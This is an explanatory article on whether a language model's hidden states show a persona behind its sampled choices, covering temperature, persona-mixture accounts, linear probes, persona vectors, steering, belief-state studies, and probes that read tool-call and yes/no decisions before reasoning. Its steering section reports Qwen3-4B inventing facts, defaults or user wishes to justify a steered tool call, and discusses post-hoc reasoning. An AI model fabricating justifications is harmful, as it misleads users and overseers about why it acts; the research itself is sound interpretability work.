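# Can a language model's hidden states show that a persona lies behind its choices?

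## How a language model's choice is sampled, and what a persona variable would be

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Because the software picks each token partly at random, the same question can get different answers, sometimes different in substance. Many researchers describe a model's text as the speech of a *persona*, a character with stable traits and preferences. The most familiar persona is the default helpful assistant. This description suggests that when the answers differ, different personas may be giving them. Researchers can also record the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer, called its hidden states, and might be able to use them to predict which answer is coming. Whether hidden states would also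 show that a persona lies behind the answer is a separate question.

Suppose a researcher offers a model two tasks, A (explain a proof in geometry) and B (write an advertisement for a mattress), and asks which it would rather do. She sends the same prompt 100 times. The model picks A in 70 answers and B in 30.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment, in which two openly available models were shown pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and chose which one to complete. The experimenters randomised which task in a pair came first, so that position would not line up with content. Unlike a split from one fixed prompt, a split pooled across both orders can come partly from the difference between the two prompts. If a model picked A in every run that listed A first and in 40 per cent of the runs that listed it second,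 for example, the pooled share would again be 70 per cent.

### From the prompt to the answer

The software splits the prompt into tokens, and the network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. At each position, every layer computes a result from the vector there and information from earlier positions, then adds that result to the vector. This running vector is called the *residual stream*, and its value at one token position and one layer is a *hidden state*, or activation. After the last layer, the network converts the hidden state at the prompt's last position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary.

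A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of token i and T is a positive number called the *temperature*, then

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Suppose the answer begins with A or B, and every other token has a negligible probability. If A's logit is about 0.85 higher than B's, the probability of A is 70 per cent at T = 1, 84 per cent at T = 0.5 and 60 per cent at T = 2. As T approaches zero, it approaches 100 per cent. The temperature is set in the software that runs the model, and the network doesn't use it to compute the logits. The researcher could therefore eliminate all 30 B answers by setting T close to zero, without changing any hidden state before the answer.

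The software then draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "A" if the number is below 0.70 and "B" otherwise. Chance enters at this step, since repeated runs share the same hidden states up to the first draw. The count of 70 is also partly due to chance. With a true probability of 0.70, a batch of 100 runs will usually contain between 61 and 79 A answers.

Many models write a sentence, or several pages of reasoning, before they state a choice, and they sample every token of it. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes this loop, in which the system draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the context, and repeats. The paper pictures the possible continuations as a tree, through which each run follows a single path. Once two runs differ in the tokens written so far, called the *sampled prefix*, their hidden states differ too.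 One run may open with a remark about the elegance of geometry and another with a joke about mattresses. When the model reaches the answer letter, A may have a probability near 1 in the first run and near 0 in the second. A 70/30 split across runs can therefore come from the sampling of a single token or build up over the sampling of hundreds.

### Three explanations of one split

On the *persona mixture* account, different samples express different personas, and the personas disagree about the tasks. Write c for the prompt and z for the persona. Then

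P(A | c) = Σ_z P(z | c) · P(A | c, z).

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, give this formula (with an integral in place of the sum) for human conversation, where z covers a speaker's emotions, beliefs and goals. It can be read as choosing a speaker first and then an utterance. In the extreme case, 70 per cent of the samples express a patient teacher who always picks the proof, and 30 per cent express a copywriter who always picks the advertisement. But two equally common personas that pick A with probabilities of 90 and 50 per cent would also result in A 70 per cent of the time. In both cases, each sample expresses a particular persona as well as giving a letter, and anyone who knew which persona it was could predict the letter better than from the overall odds alone.

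The *graded preference* account needs only one persona, which favours A by some margin and chooses probabilistically, just as someone who slightly prefers tea to coffee still orders coffee on some days. Gilg and colleagues formalise preference in a similar way, by fitting a number μ, a utility, to each task so as to make many observed choices as likely as possible. In a simple model of this type, the probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + exp(−(μ_A − μ_B))), so A is chosen 70 per cent of the time when its utility is 0.85 higher than B's. Samples that end in A and samples that end in B then express the same persona with the same preference.

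The third account is *sampling noise* with no preference behind it. The random draw adds noise on every account, but on this one the lead of 0.85 has nothing to do with the tasks. Perhaps the letter A followed questions of this form more often in the training text, or perhaps the network favours whichever option is listed first. The researcher can check this by swapping the labels, so that the advertisement becomes task A. If A is still chosen 70 times, the split followed the letter. If the proof is still chosen 70 times under its new label, something about the tasks matters, which is evidence against this account.

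Swapping the labels does not distinguish a persona mixture from a graded preference. Counting the answers does not help either, however many runs the researcher adds, because a mixture that gives A in 70 per cent of runs overall and a single persona with a 70 per cent chance of choosing A produce the same kind of sequence of A's and B's. Under either a graded preference or pure noise, when the answer is one letter, nothing before the draw distinguishes a run that will end in A from one that will end in B. Those two accounts differ only in what would happen with other prompts. The persona mixture is the only account on which the runs differ in a way that explains the choice.

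### Where the idea of a hidden persona comes from

The idea that the hidden variable z could be a persona came from attempts to describe what a text predictor is. In *Simulators*, the pseudonymous essayist janus (2022) separates the *simulator*, the learned rule for continuing text, from the *simulacra*, the characters and other things that appear when the rule runs. The same rule can produce characters with opposite goals, and janus found no evidence of a further agent behind the roles. According to janus, training also rewards a model for spreading its probability when the context leaves the next token uncertain. So even a perfect predictor should split its probability when a prompt fits several kinds of speaker.

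Shanahan and colleagues apply this picture to dialogue agents. In their view, such an agent maintains a distribution over all the characters consistent with the conversation so far, rather than committing to one role at the start. They call this distribution a superposition, and it narrows as text accumulates. They illustrate this with a game of twenty questions, in which a user asks the agent to think of an object, questions it, gives up, and asks for the answer. If the user then regenerates that last reply, the agent will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. This would not happen if the agent had fixed on an object at the beginning. They note that an agent that wrote the object down in a hidden monologue would be a different case. They take no position on whether the network explicitly represents the roles.

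One way to test for a mixture is to ask each sample a second question, though agreement between the two answers would be weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a second choice between a teaching task and an advertising task also splits 70/30. If the two choices were independent, 49 per cent of the samples would pick teaching both times. If 70 per cent of the samples expressed the teacher and 30 per cent the copywriter, the figure would be 70 per cent. However, the model produces its second answer from a transcript that already contains the first, and it is likely to continue consistently. The two answers can therefore agree, like the replies in the guessing game, even if no persona was there before the first answer.

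The version of the idea closest to current chat assistants is in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post by researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude. They argue that a model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training (the long first phase of text prediction), that post-training, which turns the predictor into a product, refines one of them, the Assistant, and that the Assistant's traits then largely explain what users see. Formally, the persona selection model treats post-training as evidence that raises the weight of some hypotheses about the Assistant and lowers the weight of others. The result is still a probability distribution over Assistant personas, and randomness during a run can affect which one that run simulates, so the account at least allows for a persona mixture. Marks and colleagues add that they do not know how completely personas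 explain an assistant's behaviour.

One of their own observations fits a graded preference just as well. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message announcing a coin flip in which heads meant a probability exercise, one of the tasks the model most prefers, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The message broke off before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Over 50 variants, half of them with heads and tails reversed, the post-trained model favoured the preferred outcome, while the pre-trained model it was built from typically stayed around 50 per cent. So a preference can show up directly in the probabilities of a single token. These figures don't show whether the rare "tails" would go with a different persona or would just be a less likely result of sampling.

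Kang and colleagues give a reason to expect less mixing in chat assistants than in base models, which have only been pre-trained. They regard base models as mixtures of personas, and argue that instruction tuning, a common form of post-training, makes the personality component of z largely independent of the context, leaving one consistent voice. In their tests on five collections of dialogue, instruction-tuned models predicted their own output very well and human utterances much less well, while base models predicted both about equally well. These results are evidence that instruction tuning narrows the range of text, but they don't measure how many personas stand behind a choice between two tasks. The distribution that Marks and colleagues describe could be narrow and still include more than one persona.

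Any distribution over answers can be written as a mixture in many ways, so the equation holds whether or not the network contains anything that corresponds to z. More importantly, although the equation can be read as choosing a speaker first, the actual procedure draws only tokens, so a persona can come to differ between runs only through the tokens drawn. Kang and colleagues make a related point about a prompt that specifies a few demographic traits. Two runs from it may produce incompatible further traits. This is not an error, because the prompt describes many people and each run has continued with a different subset of them. Kang and colleagues write that the new traits are not already embedded in the prompt or in the model's activations over it.

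### Probes, persona directions and steering

Looking for a persona in hidden states requires a guess about what form it would take there. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) hypothesize that traits correspond to directions in activation space, that these directions together make up a "persona space", and that a persona is a stable region of that space. Researchers have several tools for checking parts of these hypotheses.

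A *linear probe* predicts a label from a hidden state x by computing a weighted sum, w·x + b. Training finds the weights w and the constant b that best reproduce the known labels. Gilg and colleagues, for instance, trained probes to predict a task's utility from the residual stream at the token that closes the user's message. For the 100 samples, the label would be the letter finally chosen. Since a hidden state holds thousands of numbers, a probe can fit 100 labels by accident, so only its score on samples kept out of training shows whether it can predict the choice.

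The usual score for a two-way label is the *AUC* (or AUROC), the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. With 70 A samples and 30 B samples, there are 2,100 pairs of one A and one B. If the probe gives the A sample the higher value in 1,680 of them, the AUC is 0.80. Accuracy can be high even when a probe has learned nothing about individual samples. Always guessing A would be right 70 per cent of the time here, but a probe that gave every sample the same value would have an AUC of 0.5, because ties count as half.

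A *persona direction*, or persona vector, starts from a trait instead of a choice. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, applied it to a small open model, Qwen 2.5-7B, and the trait of altruism. They put 50 moral dilemmas to the model, each with five prefixes that encouraged altruism and five that discouraged it. A second model rated every response from 0 to 100 for altruism, and Sun and Zhang kept only those pairs in which the altruistic response scored at least 50 and its counterpart less. They averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each response and took the difference of the means:

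v = mean(trait present) − mean(trait absent).

The same dilemmas occur on both sides, so their subject matter largely cancels out. The trait remains, along with anything else the two sets of prefixes changed, such as tone.

The *projection* of a hidden state h on v is the inner product h·v, which some researchers divide by the length of v. A higher value means the state lies further in the direction of the trait. With v = (2, 0), the state (3, 5) projects to 6 and the state (1, 5) to 2, and the state's second coordinate makes no difference. For the 100 samples, the researcher could build a direction for the teacher persona, project a hidden state from each run on it, and compute the AUC of the projections for A against B. This would be a more specific test than a probe trained on the letters, because such a probe may pick up anything that accompanies the choice, including preparation to write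 a particular letter, whereas the teacher direction is built without using the 100 choices.

In *steering*, the researcher replaces h with h + βv while the model runs. The number β sets the strength, and a negative β pushes h away from the trait. Sun and Zhang varied β from −5 to 5 at layer 20 of the model's 28, and found that the text lost coherence towards the extremes. If steering towards the teacher raised the share of A from 70 to 90 per cent, the direction could evidently influence the choice. Steering could have this effect even if the projections of the original 100 samples were unrelated to which of them picked A.

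## What hidden states can and cannot predict before the first sampled token

Suppose the researcher runs the same prompt 100 times and records the hidden state at the last position of the prompt, just before the model writes anything. She will get the same vector every time, because the network has no random component and the same weights and tokens produce the same numbers. Any probe will therefore give all 100 runs the same score, as will a projection on the teacher direction, so the AUC is exactly 0.5.

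A more elaborate probe, another layer or an earlier position in the prompt would make no difference. Reading the prompt's hidden states after the run wouldn't help either, because each position takes in information only from itself and earlier positions, so later tokens leave those states unchanged. The argument holds only for prompts that match token for token. If a chat service inserts the time of day, or the experimenter swaps the order of the two tasks, c changes and so does h.

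The hidden state determines the probabilities of the first token. When the answer is a single letter, a probe trained on many prompts could therefore learn to read the 70 per cent share before the model has written anything. The sampler's random numbers determine which runs make up that 70 per cent. The network never receives these numbers, only the resulting token as input to its next step.

A model may silently settle on a persona in its hidden states by the end of the prompt, but it would then settle on the same persona in every run. If it silently chose the teacher, it would do so in all 100 runs, including the 30 that end in B. Likewise, in Shanahan and colleagues' game of twenty questions, a silent choice of the secret object couldn't explain why one run ends with a piano and another with a kettle. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which describes a version of the game for students,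 compares it to a variant described by the physicist John Archibald Wheeler, in which nobody has chosen a word beforehand and the answers gradually create one.

### Rounding differences between runs

On real hardware, the 100 vectors may differ slightly. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Thinking Machines' post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A network performs an enormous number of additions for each token.

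In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at a temperature of zero in 12 configurations, varying the type of graphics chip, the number of chips and the number of requests processed together. With a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the configurations. With a 32-bit format, its accuracy did not vary. In another example, two answers to the same question diverged at a point where "know" had a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent in one answer, while "know" had 46.64 per cent and "have" 46.65 per cent in the other.

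Such differences also occur on a single machine. Yuan and colleagues explain them partly by the unpredictable order in which parallel threads on a chip finish. Thinking Machines disputes this for the ordinary forward pass, which gives the same numbers whenever the server receives the same set of requests. It says the differences arise because a server processes several users' requests as one batch, and the size of the batch changes the order of the additions. The company asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times, at a temperature of zero, to talk about Richard Feynman. The completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", and the full completions included 80 different texts. After the company replaced the relevant code with versions that add in a fixed order, all 1,000 were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference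 in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a similar result for SGLang, a program that serves models. In 50 trials of a single prompt, the normal mode produced three or four different outputs, depending on the attention code in use, and the deterministic mode produced one.

So a probe could, in principle, find small differences between the researcher's 100 vectors, but they would barely help it predict the sampled letter. Suppose rounding shifts p(A) by three percentage points, about as much as it shifted "know", so that p(A) is 0.685 in half the runs and 0.715 in the other half. A probe that read these values perfectly would reach an AUC of about 0.52. The researcher can also remove the differences by computing h once and drawing 100 letters from the resulting probabilities. She would still get about 70 A's and 30 B's.

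Rounding could decide the outcome only if the temperature is zero and the two letters are almost exactly tied. A probe on the last prompt position might then predict individual answers very well, but its predictions would reflect how busy the server was, not a persona. If rounding flips an early token in a long answer, the rest of the text may develop differently, as it would after a different random draw, but the hidden states before that token would still differ only by rounding error.

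### Why the share alone cannot identify a mixture

Because everything in the prompt that could affect the first token acts through the hidden states, the mixture formula can be rewritten with h in place of the prompt:

p(A | h) = Σ_k p(k | h) · p(A | k).

Here p(k | h) is the weight on persona k, and p(A | k) is the chance that persona k picks A. For the teacher and the copywriter, the sum is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70. For a single persona with a graded preference, it is 1 × 0.70 = 0.70. Within each case, h is the same on every run.

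A persona mixture does not imply an AUC above 0.5 at the end of the prompt, so an AUC of 0.5 there is not evidence against one.

Successful predictions can mislead too. Let Y be 1 when a run picks A and 0 when it picks B. The variance of Y over a collection of runs splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | h]) + E[Var(Y | h)].

The first part of the variance measures how much the share of A changes as h changes from prompt to prompt. The second is the average variation among runs that have the same h. With a single prompt, the first part is zero and the second is the whole variance, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

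Now suppose the researcher uses 100 prompts, each with a different pair of tasks, and runs each prompt 100 times. On half the prompts p(A) is 0.9, and on the other half it is 0.1. Over all 10,000 runs, A and B are equally common and the variance is 0.25, of which 0.16 lies between prompts and 0.09 within them. A probe that reads p(A) perfectly from h will explain 64 per cent of the variance and reach an AUC of 0.90. The probe does this only by distinguishing prompts that favour A from prompts that favour B. For any one prompt the AUC is still 0.5, so the high overall scores don't show that the probe can predict which runs of the same prompt will end in A.

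Both accounts can produce the 0.90. If the model mixes personas, the teacher's weight might be 0.9 for some prompts and 0.1 for others. If a single persona has a graded preference, its utility for A might be 2.2 higher than its utility for B in the first group and 2.2 lower in the second. The probe shows that hidden states carry information about the share, but that information is the same whichever mechanism produces the share.

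The two accounts do make different predictions about steering, and changing the prompt may also help distinguish them. Kang and colleagues recommend a long autobiographical backstory as a way to keep a base model to roughly one person. If the share of A stayed near 70 per cent under a wide range of backstories, it would be hard to defend the idea of a mixture of people with firm and opposite choices. A change in the share would be less informative. If a teacher's backstory raised it to 100 per cent, the backstory might have selected a teacher already in the mixture, or it might have changed the preferences of a single persona.

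### When the answer has an opening word

The accounts can predict different results once the model writes something before its choice. Suppose the model begins with either "Sure" or "Well" and then names an option. Persona 1 has weight 0.7 and always picks A, and persona 2 has weight 0.3 and always picks B. Persona 1 opens with "Sure" 80 per cent of the time, and persona 2 does so 30 per cent of the time. The expected counts over 1,000 runs are as follows.

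| Opening word | Runs ending in A (persona 1) | Runs ending in B (persona 2) | Total | Share of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 560 | 90 | 650 | 0.86 |
| "Well" | 140 | 210 | 350 | 0.40 |
| Either | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 0.70 |

Before the opening word is sampled, every run has the same hidden state, so a probe's AUC is 0.5. Afterwards there are two hidden states, one for "Sure" and one for "Well", and a probe can score the "Sure" runs higher. If we draw one A run and one B run at random, the probability that the A run has "Sure" and the B run has "Well" is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the probe ranks these pairs correctly. The probability that both runs have the same opener is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38, and these ties count as half. The AUC is therefore 0.56 + 0.38/2 = 0.75.

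Splitting the variance leads to the same conclusion. "Sure" raises the chance of A by 0.16 in 65 per cent of runs, and "Well" lowers it by 0.30 in the other 35 per cent. The variance of these shifts is about 0.048, or 23 per cent of the original variance of 0.21.

A single persona might instead pick A 70 per cent of the time whatever its opener. The model would still begin some answers with "Sure" and others with "Well", and the hidden states after the two words would still differ. But the chance of A would be 0.70 after both, so the AUC would stay at 0.5 and the opener would explain none of the variance in the choice.

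Chance enters at the sampler in both cases. The open question is whether an early draw puts the run into a lasting state that then shapes the choice, or whether the draw of the answer token itself decides it. The example with two personas has some of each. After "Sure" there is still a 14 per cent chance of B, and the draw of the letter accounts for the remaining 77 per cent of the variance. This uncertainty remains even though neither persona is ever in doubt about its choice, because a run has no persona beyond what its text implies. The network can only compute that "Sure" makes persona 1 more likely, and both personas remain possible until the letter appears.

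With a longer prefix, the choice can depend less on the final draw. If the answer had three such words before the choice, each drawn independently once the persona is given, the chance of A would be 98 per cent after three "Sures" and 5 per cent after three "Wells". The AUC would be about 0.90, and the words would explain half of the variance. Statisticians use the same calculation to classify people. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) treats a new user of a system as matching one of a fixed list of AI-generated personas, and updates the probability of each persona after every answer. However, the user exists before the first question and the answers reveal what the user is like, whereas the sampled words in a language model's run make the run more like one persona than another.

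In the example with one opener, a text-only baseline would predict the choice exactly as well as the probe, because the hidden state contains no more information about the choice than the word "Sure" does. With pages of reasoning, a hidden state might be a much more convenient summary than the text, but it is still a function of the prompt and the sampled prefix. Experiments that resample one prompt therefore have to compare a probe with a predictor given the same text.

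An AUC of 0.75 wouldn't show that the lasting state is a persona, either. The figures in the table would be the same if "Sure" simply tended to come before the letter A in the training text. A teacher persona should also make the model explain things patiently, prefer teaching in other choices, and show the teacher's other traits in the runs that open with "Sure". If the opener predicts only the letter, calling the state a persona adds little to the explanation.

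### Belief states in small transformers

The calculation that raises persona 1's weight from 0.70 to 0.86 applies Bayes' rule. There is some evidence that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, represent the results of such calculations in their hidden states.

The line of research began with Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained small transformers on the output of hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a simple random machine that is always in one of several states, and at each step it emits a token and moves to a state (possibly the same one), with fixed probabilities. An observer sees only the tokens. If the observer knows the machine's rules, the best available summary of the past is a *belief state*, a list η of the probabilities that the machine is now in each of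 its states. After a token x, the new belief is

η′ = ηT^(x) / (ηT^(x)**1**),

where the matrix T^(x) contains the probability of emitting x and moving from each state to each other one, and **1** is a column of ones, which makes the denominator the total probability of x. In the example with two openers, the states are the personas, which never change during a run. The belief starts at (0.7, 0.3). Multiplying by the chances of "Sure" gives (0.56, 0.09), and dividing by the sum, 0.65, gives (0.86, 0.14).

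Shai and colleagues' main experiment used a process named Mess3, with three states and three tokens. Since the three probabilities in a belief add up to 1, each belief is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs an observer can reach form a fractal. They trained a transformer only on sequences of tokens, then recorded its final residual stream, which had 64 dimensions, and used linear regression to map each vector to the correct belief. The mapped points reproduced the fractal. A map fitted on 20 per cent of the data still worked on the remaining 80 per cent. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The fractal emerged gradually over training, so the network's design alone did not produce it.

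In Mess3, different beliefs imply different probabilities for the next token, so a network that represents only its next prediction might appear to represent beliefs. A second process, which emits two random bits followed by a third that depends on both, can distinguish the two because many of its 36 belief states give identical predictions for the next token. The distances between the network's representations closely matched the distances between the correct beliefs (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and matched the distances between next-token predictions much less well (0.31). For this process, the beliefs could be read only from all the layers together.

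This second result bears on the choice between tasks. A persona mixture and a graded preference can both give 70 per cent for the next letter but different probabilities for what follows, such as whether a second choice agrees with the first. A network that predicts whole conversations well would need to distinguish the two, even where they give the same next token. So the hidden state at the end of the prompt plausibly contains a readable distribution over personas. This distribution could be evidence for a mixture, but it would be the same in all 100 runs, so it would not predict any individual run.

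Shai and colleagues suggest something similar. They describe the different users in a body of training text as separate components of one large process, so a model has to infer from the context both which user is writing and what state that user is in. They didn't test this idea. Their processes had three to five states and two or three tokens, whereas a language model has a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens. They expect that a full belief state for natural language would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a network could hold only a compressed version. They also didn't change the hidden states to see whether the network uses the beliefs it represents.

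### Later work on belief states

Later work has filled some of these gaps. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) studies how attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, modifies the ideal Bayesian updates. A network's representation may therefore differ systematically from the Bayesian one.

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained small transformers on sequences produced by two artificial agents that respond to each other. The networks kept their beliefs about each agent in separate parts of the residual stream, and a linear probe recovered both with an R² of at least 0.992. When Ehrlich and colleagues replaced the belief about one agent with the belief that a different sequence would have produced, the network's predictions moved about 98 per cent of the way to those the new belief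 implies. The method did not work for every process they tried.

Separate beliefs also need fewer dimensions than a joint belief. If two agents each have three internal states and one agent has two possible actions, a joint belief needs up to 17 dimensions, while a pair of separate beliefs needs 7. Shai and colleagues' worry about dimensions is therefore less severe for processes that divide in this way. A conversation between a user and an assistant may be such a process, but Ehrlich and colleagues leave pretrained language models to future work.

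*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, by Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), is the most relevant follow-up for large models. They gave six open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families prompts of 20,000 letters, generated by 40 hidden Markov models and using only the letters F, Q and, in some cases, V. The language models had not been trained on this task and had to infer the process from the prompt. The language models' predictions improved quickly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. From the last 5,000 positions, linear probes recovered the correct belief with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the process and the model.

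For Mess3, Balcells and colleagues could not tell whether the models represented beliefs or only next-token probabilities, because a linear map can convert either into the other. For two of the other three families of processes, the hidden states contained more information about the belief than the next-token probabilities did. For the third, the result depended on the settings. Even a high R² doesn't come entirely from tracking the full process, because in most families the probes also scored surprisingly well on hidden states from sequences with no structure beyond the previous letter.

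Balcells and colleagues also replaced the belief at the last ten positions with a different one, and the models' predictions moved towards those that the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief did not move them towards that target. This is better evidence that the models use the representation than a probe alone can provide. But changing the belief usually changes the implied next-token probabilities as well, and the paper leaves open whether the additional information in the belief affects predictions further ahead. This matters for a persona because a persona is supposed to influence many later choices, not just the next word.

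The probes in this experiment distinguish positions that follow different sequences of letters. Even a probe with an R² of 0.99 can't predict the next letter any better than the probabilities implied by the belief allow. Balcells and colleagues could check the probes against the correct belief at every position because they knew the rules of each process. Nobody knows the rules by which human authors or a trained assistant produce text, so nobody can compute the correct weight of the teacher after the prompt about geometry and mattresses. Researchers who want to read such weights from a large model have to use substitute labels, such as the persona the model was instructed to adopt, and a probe may then learn to recognise the instruction instead.

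## Probes that read a decision before the reasoning starts

Nobody can label a prompt with the correct weight of the teacher persona, but a model's final decision is easy to record. Two groups of researchers have used that decision as the label for a probe. They gave many different questions to models that reason in writing before answering, and read the hidden state just before the reasoning began.

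### The decision to call a tool

Many chat models can use tools, such as a weather service, by writing a command that other software carries out. The model has to decide whether a request needs a tool. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied this decision in two open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Both are reasoning models, which write out a passage of deliberation, called a chain of thought, before they reply.

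The requests came from two benchmarks. In When2Call, about 57 per cent of the examples call for a tool. In the others, the model should answer directly, ask for missing information or admit that it can't help. The researchers built the second benchmark from parts of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). It includes simple requests that a listed tool can handle and requests that none of the listed tools fits.

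For each request, the model wrote its reasoning and its reply, and the researchers labelled the run "tool" or "no tool" according to what the model did. They then trained logistic probes, which turn a weighted sum of the hidden state into a probability:

p(tool) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·x)).

They trained a separate probe for each combination of layer and position, using about every fourth layer and nine positions ranging from the end of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. They tested each probe on requests it had not been trained on.

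Before the first reasoning token, the best probes had an AUC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. The AUC dropped about 5 per cent of the way into the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the reasoning introduces uncertainty at first. But the AUC could also drop without the decision changing. At the end of the prompt, a probe reads the same kind of position in every run, but a little later it reads whatever word the model has reached, and the hidden state there may mostly reflect that word. The network can still get the decision from the earlier positions.

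The prediction at the end of the prompt agreed with the prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80 per cent of the time, and the later prediction matched the model's action almost perfectly. So the early probe predicted the wrong action in up to a fifth of the runs. It may have misread a decision that was already settled, or the reasoning may have changed the decision. Another run of the same request might also have ended the other way.

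To test whether the direction influences the decision, Esakkiraja and colleagues subtracted the mean hidden state of the "no tool" runs from that of the "tool" runs and steered the model with the difference. They tried three strengths on 100 new requests for each change, from "tool" to "no tool" and the reverse. With reasoning on, steering at the greatest strength changed the following shares of decisions.

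| Model and benchmark | From tool to no tool | From no tool to tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 7 to 79 per cent. The upper figure matches the table, but the lower one doesn't match the lowest rate at either the greatest strength (11 per cent) or the weakest (3 per cent with reasoning and 2 per cent without it). The paper also gives 49 per cent for one group of 100 requests but elsewhere reports 45 changed decisions in the same group. Neither discrepancy affects the main result, which is that steering changed many decisions but left most unchanged in about half of the groups.

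As a control, the researchers steered with an unrelated direction, one that separates true statements from false ones, and no decisions changed. The effect therefore depends on which direction is used.

The reasoning often adapted to the steered decision. Asked to play the song "Baby Shark" when its only tool set the volume, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music. When steered, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Two other language models classified how the reasoning changed, and their classifications agreed in 58 cases where steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool on When2Call. In 53 of these, both found that Qwen3-4B had invented facts, default values or user wishes to support the call.

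### Yes/no questions answered after reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, ran a similar test on five smaller chat models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, none trained specifically as reasoning models. Each model answered four kinds of yes/no questions: whether a sentence contains an anachronism (such as a soldier at Iwo Jima speaking into his iPhone), whether a conclusion follows from some premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sports is plausible.

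Each prompt contained four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:". The models then wrote their reasoning and chose (A) or (B), at a temperature of 0.7. The researchers randomised which letter stood for "yes" and labelled each answer "yes" or "no" rather than (A) or (B), so a preference for one letter could not explain the results.

For each kind of question, they used 500 examples to build a direction and another 500 to test it. The direction w was the mean hidden state at the final colon for runs that ended in "yes", minus the mean for runs that ended in "no". They scored each test question by the cosine similarity between its hidden state and w. The table gives the AUC at the best layer and the average change in accuracy when the models reasoned first, calculated from the paper's figures.

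| Kind of question | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average gain in accuracy from reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.2 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 | 0.878 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.778 | 9.7 |
| Social judgements | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.998 | −0.2 |
| Sports | 0.924 | 0.956 | 0.808 | 0.903 | 0.961 | 9.4 |

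Cox and colleagues argue that the probes scored low on logical deduction because reasoning is useful there, and an answer that a model works out while it writes can't be in the hidden state beforehand. The averages fit this only in part, because reasoning helped almost as much on sports, where the probes did much better. The pattern is reversed within logical deduction, where Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning (24 points) and had the highest AUC, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest.

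Another of their experiments suggests that the probes may have missed answers that didn't depend on the reasoning. They took 50 correct responses for each model and kind of question, replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, and made the model answer immediately. On logical deduction, three of the five models changed at most one answer in 50, and these three had the lowest AUCs. The prompt was apparently enough for these models to reach the same answer. But they could have computed it after the ellipsis, when they had to output a letter, rather than at the colon, where the probe was reading. A low AUC at one position therefore doesn't show that the answer is still undetermined.

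Cox and colleagues also steered the models during generation by adding αw at every position after the prompt. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and steered it towards the wrong answer. As a control, they also steered with a random direction for each question, orthogonal to w and of the same length. If answers changed only because a large push damages a model's reasoning, the random directions should have changed them about as often.

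Steering along w changed more answers than steering along random directions in every combination of model and task, and the difference was largest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The effect of the random directions often levelled off at around half of the answers, which is what guessing between two options would produce. At high strengths, the models also began to write responses from which no answer could be extracted.

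Cox and colleagues kept steering while the model produced its answer, so part of the effect could come from making "yes" or "no" more likely at that point. They acknowledge this and leave open whether the steering had changed an early commitment. Esakkiraja and colleagues also steered throughout the response, so their results have the same ambiguity.

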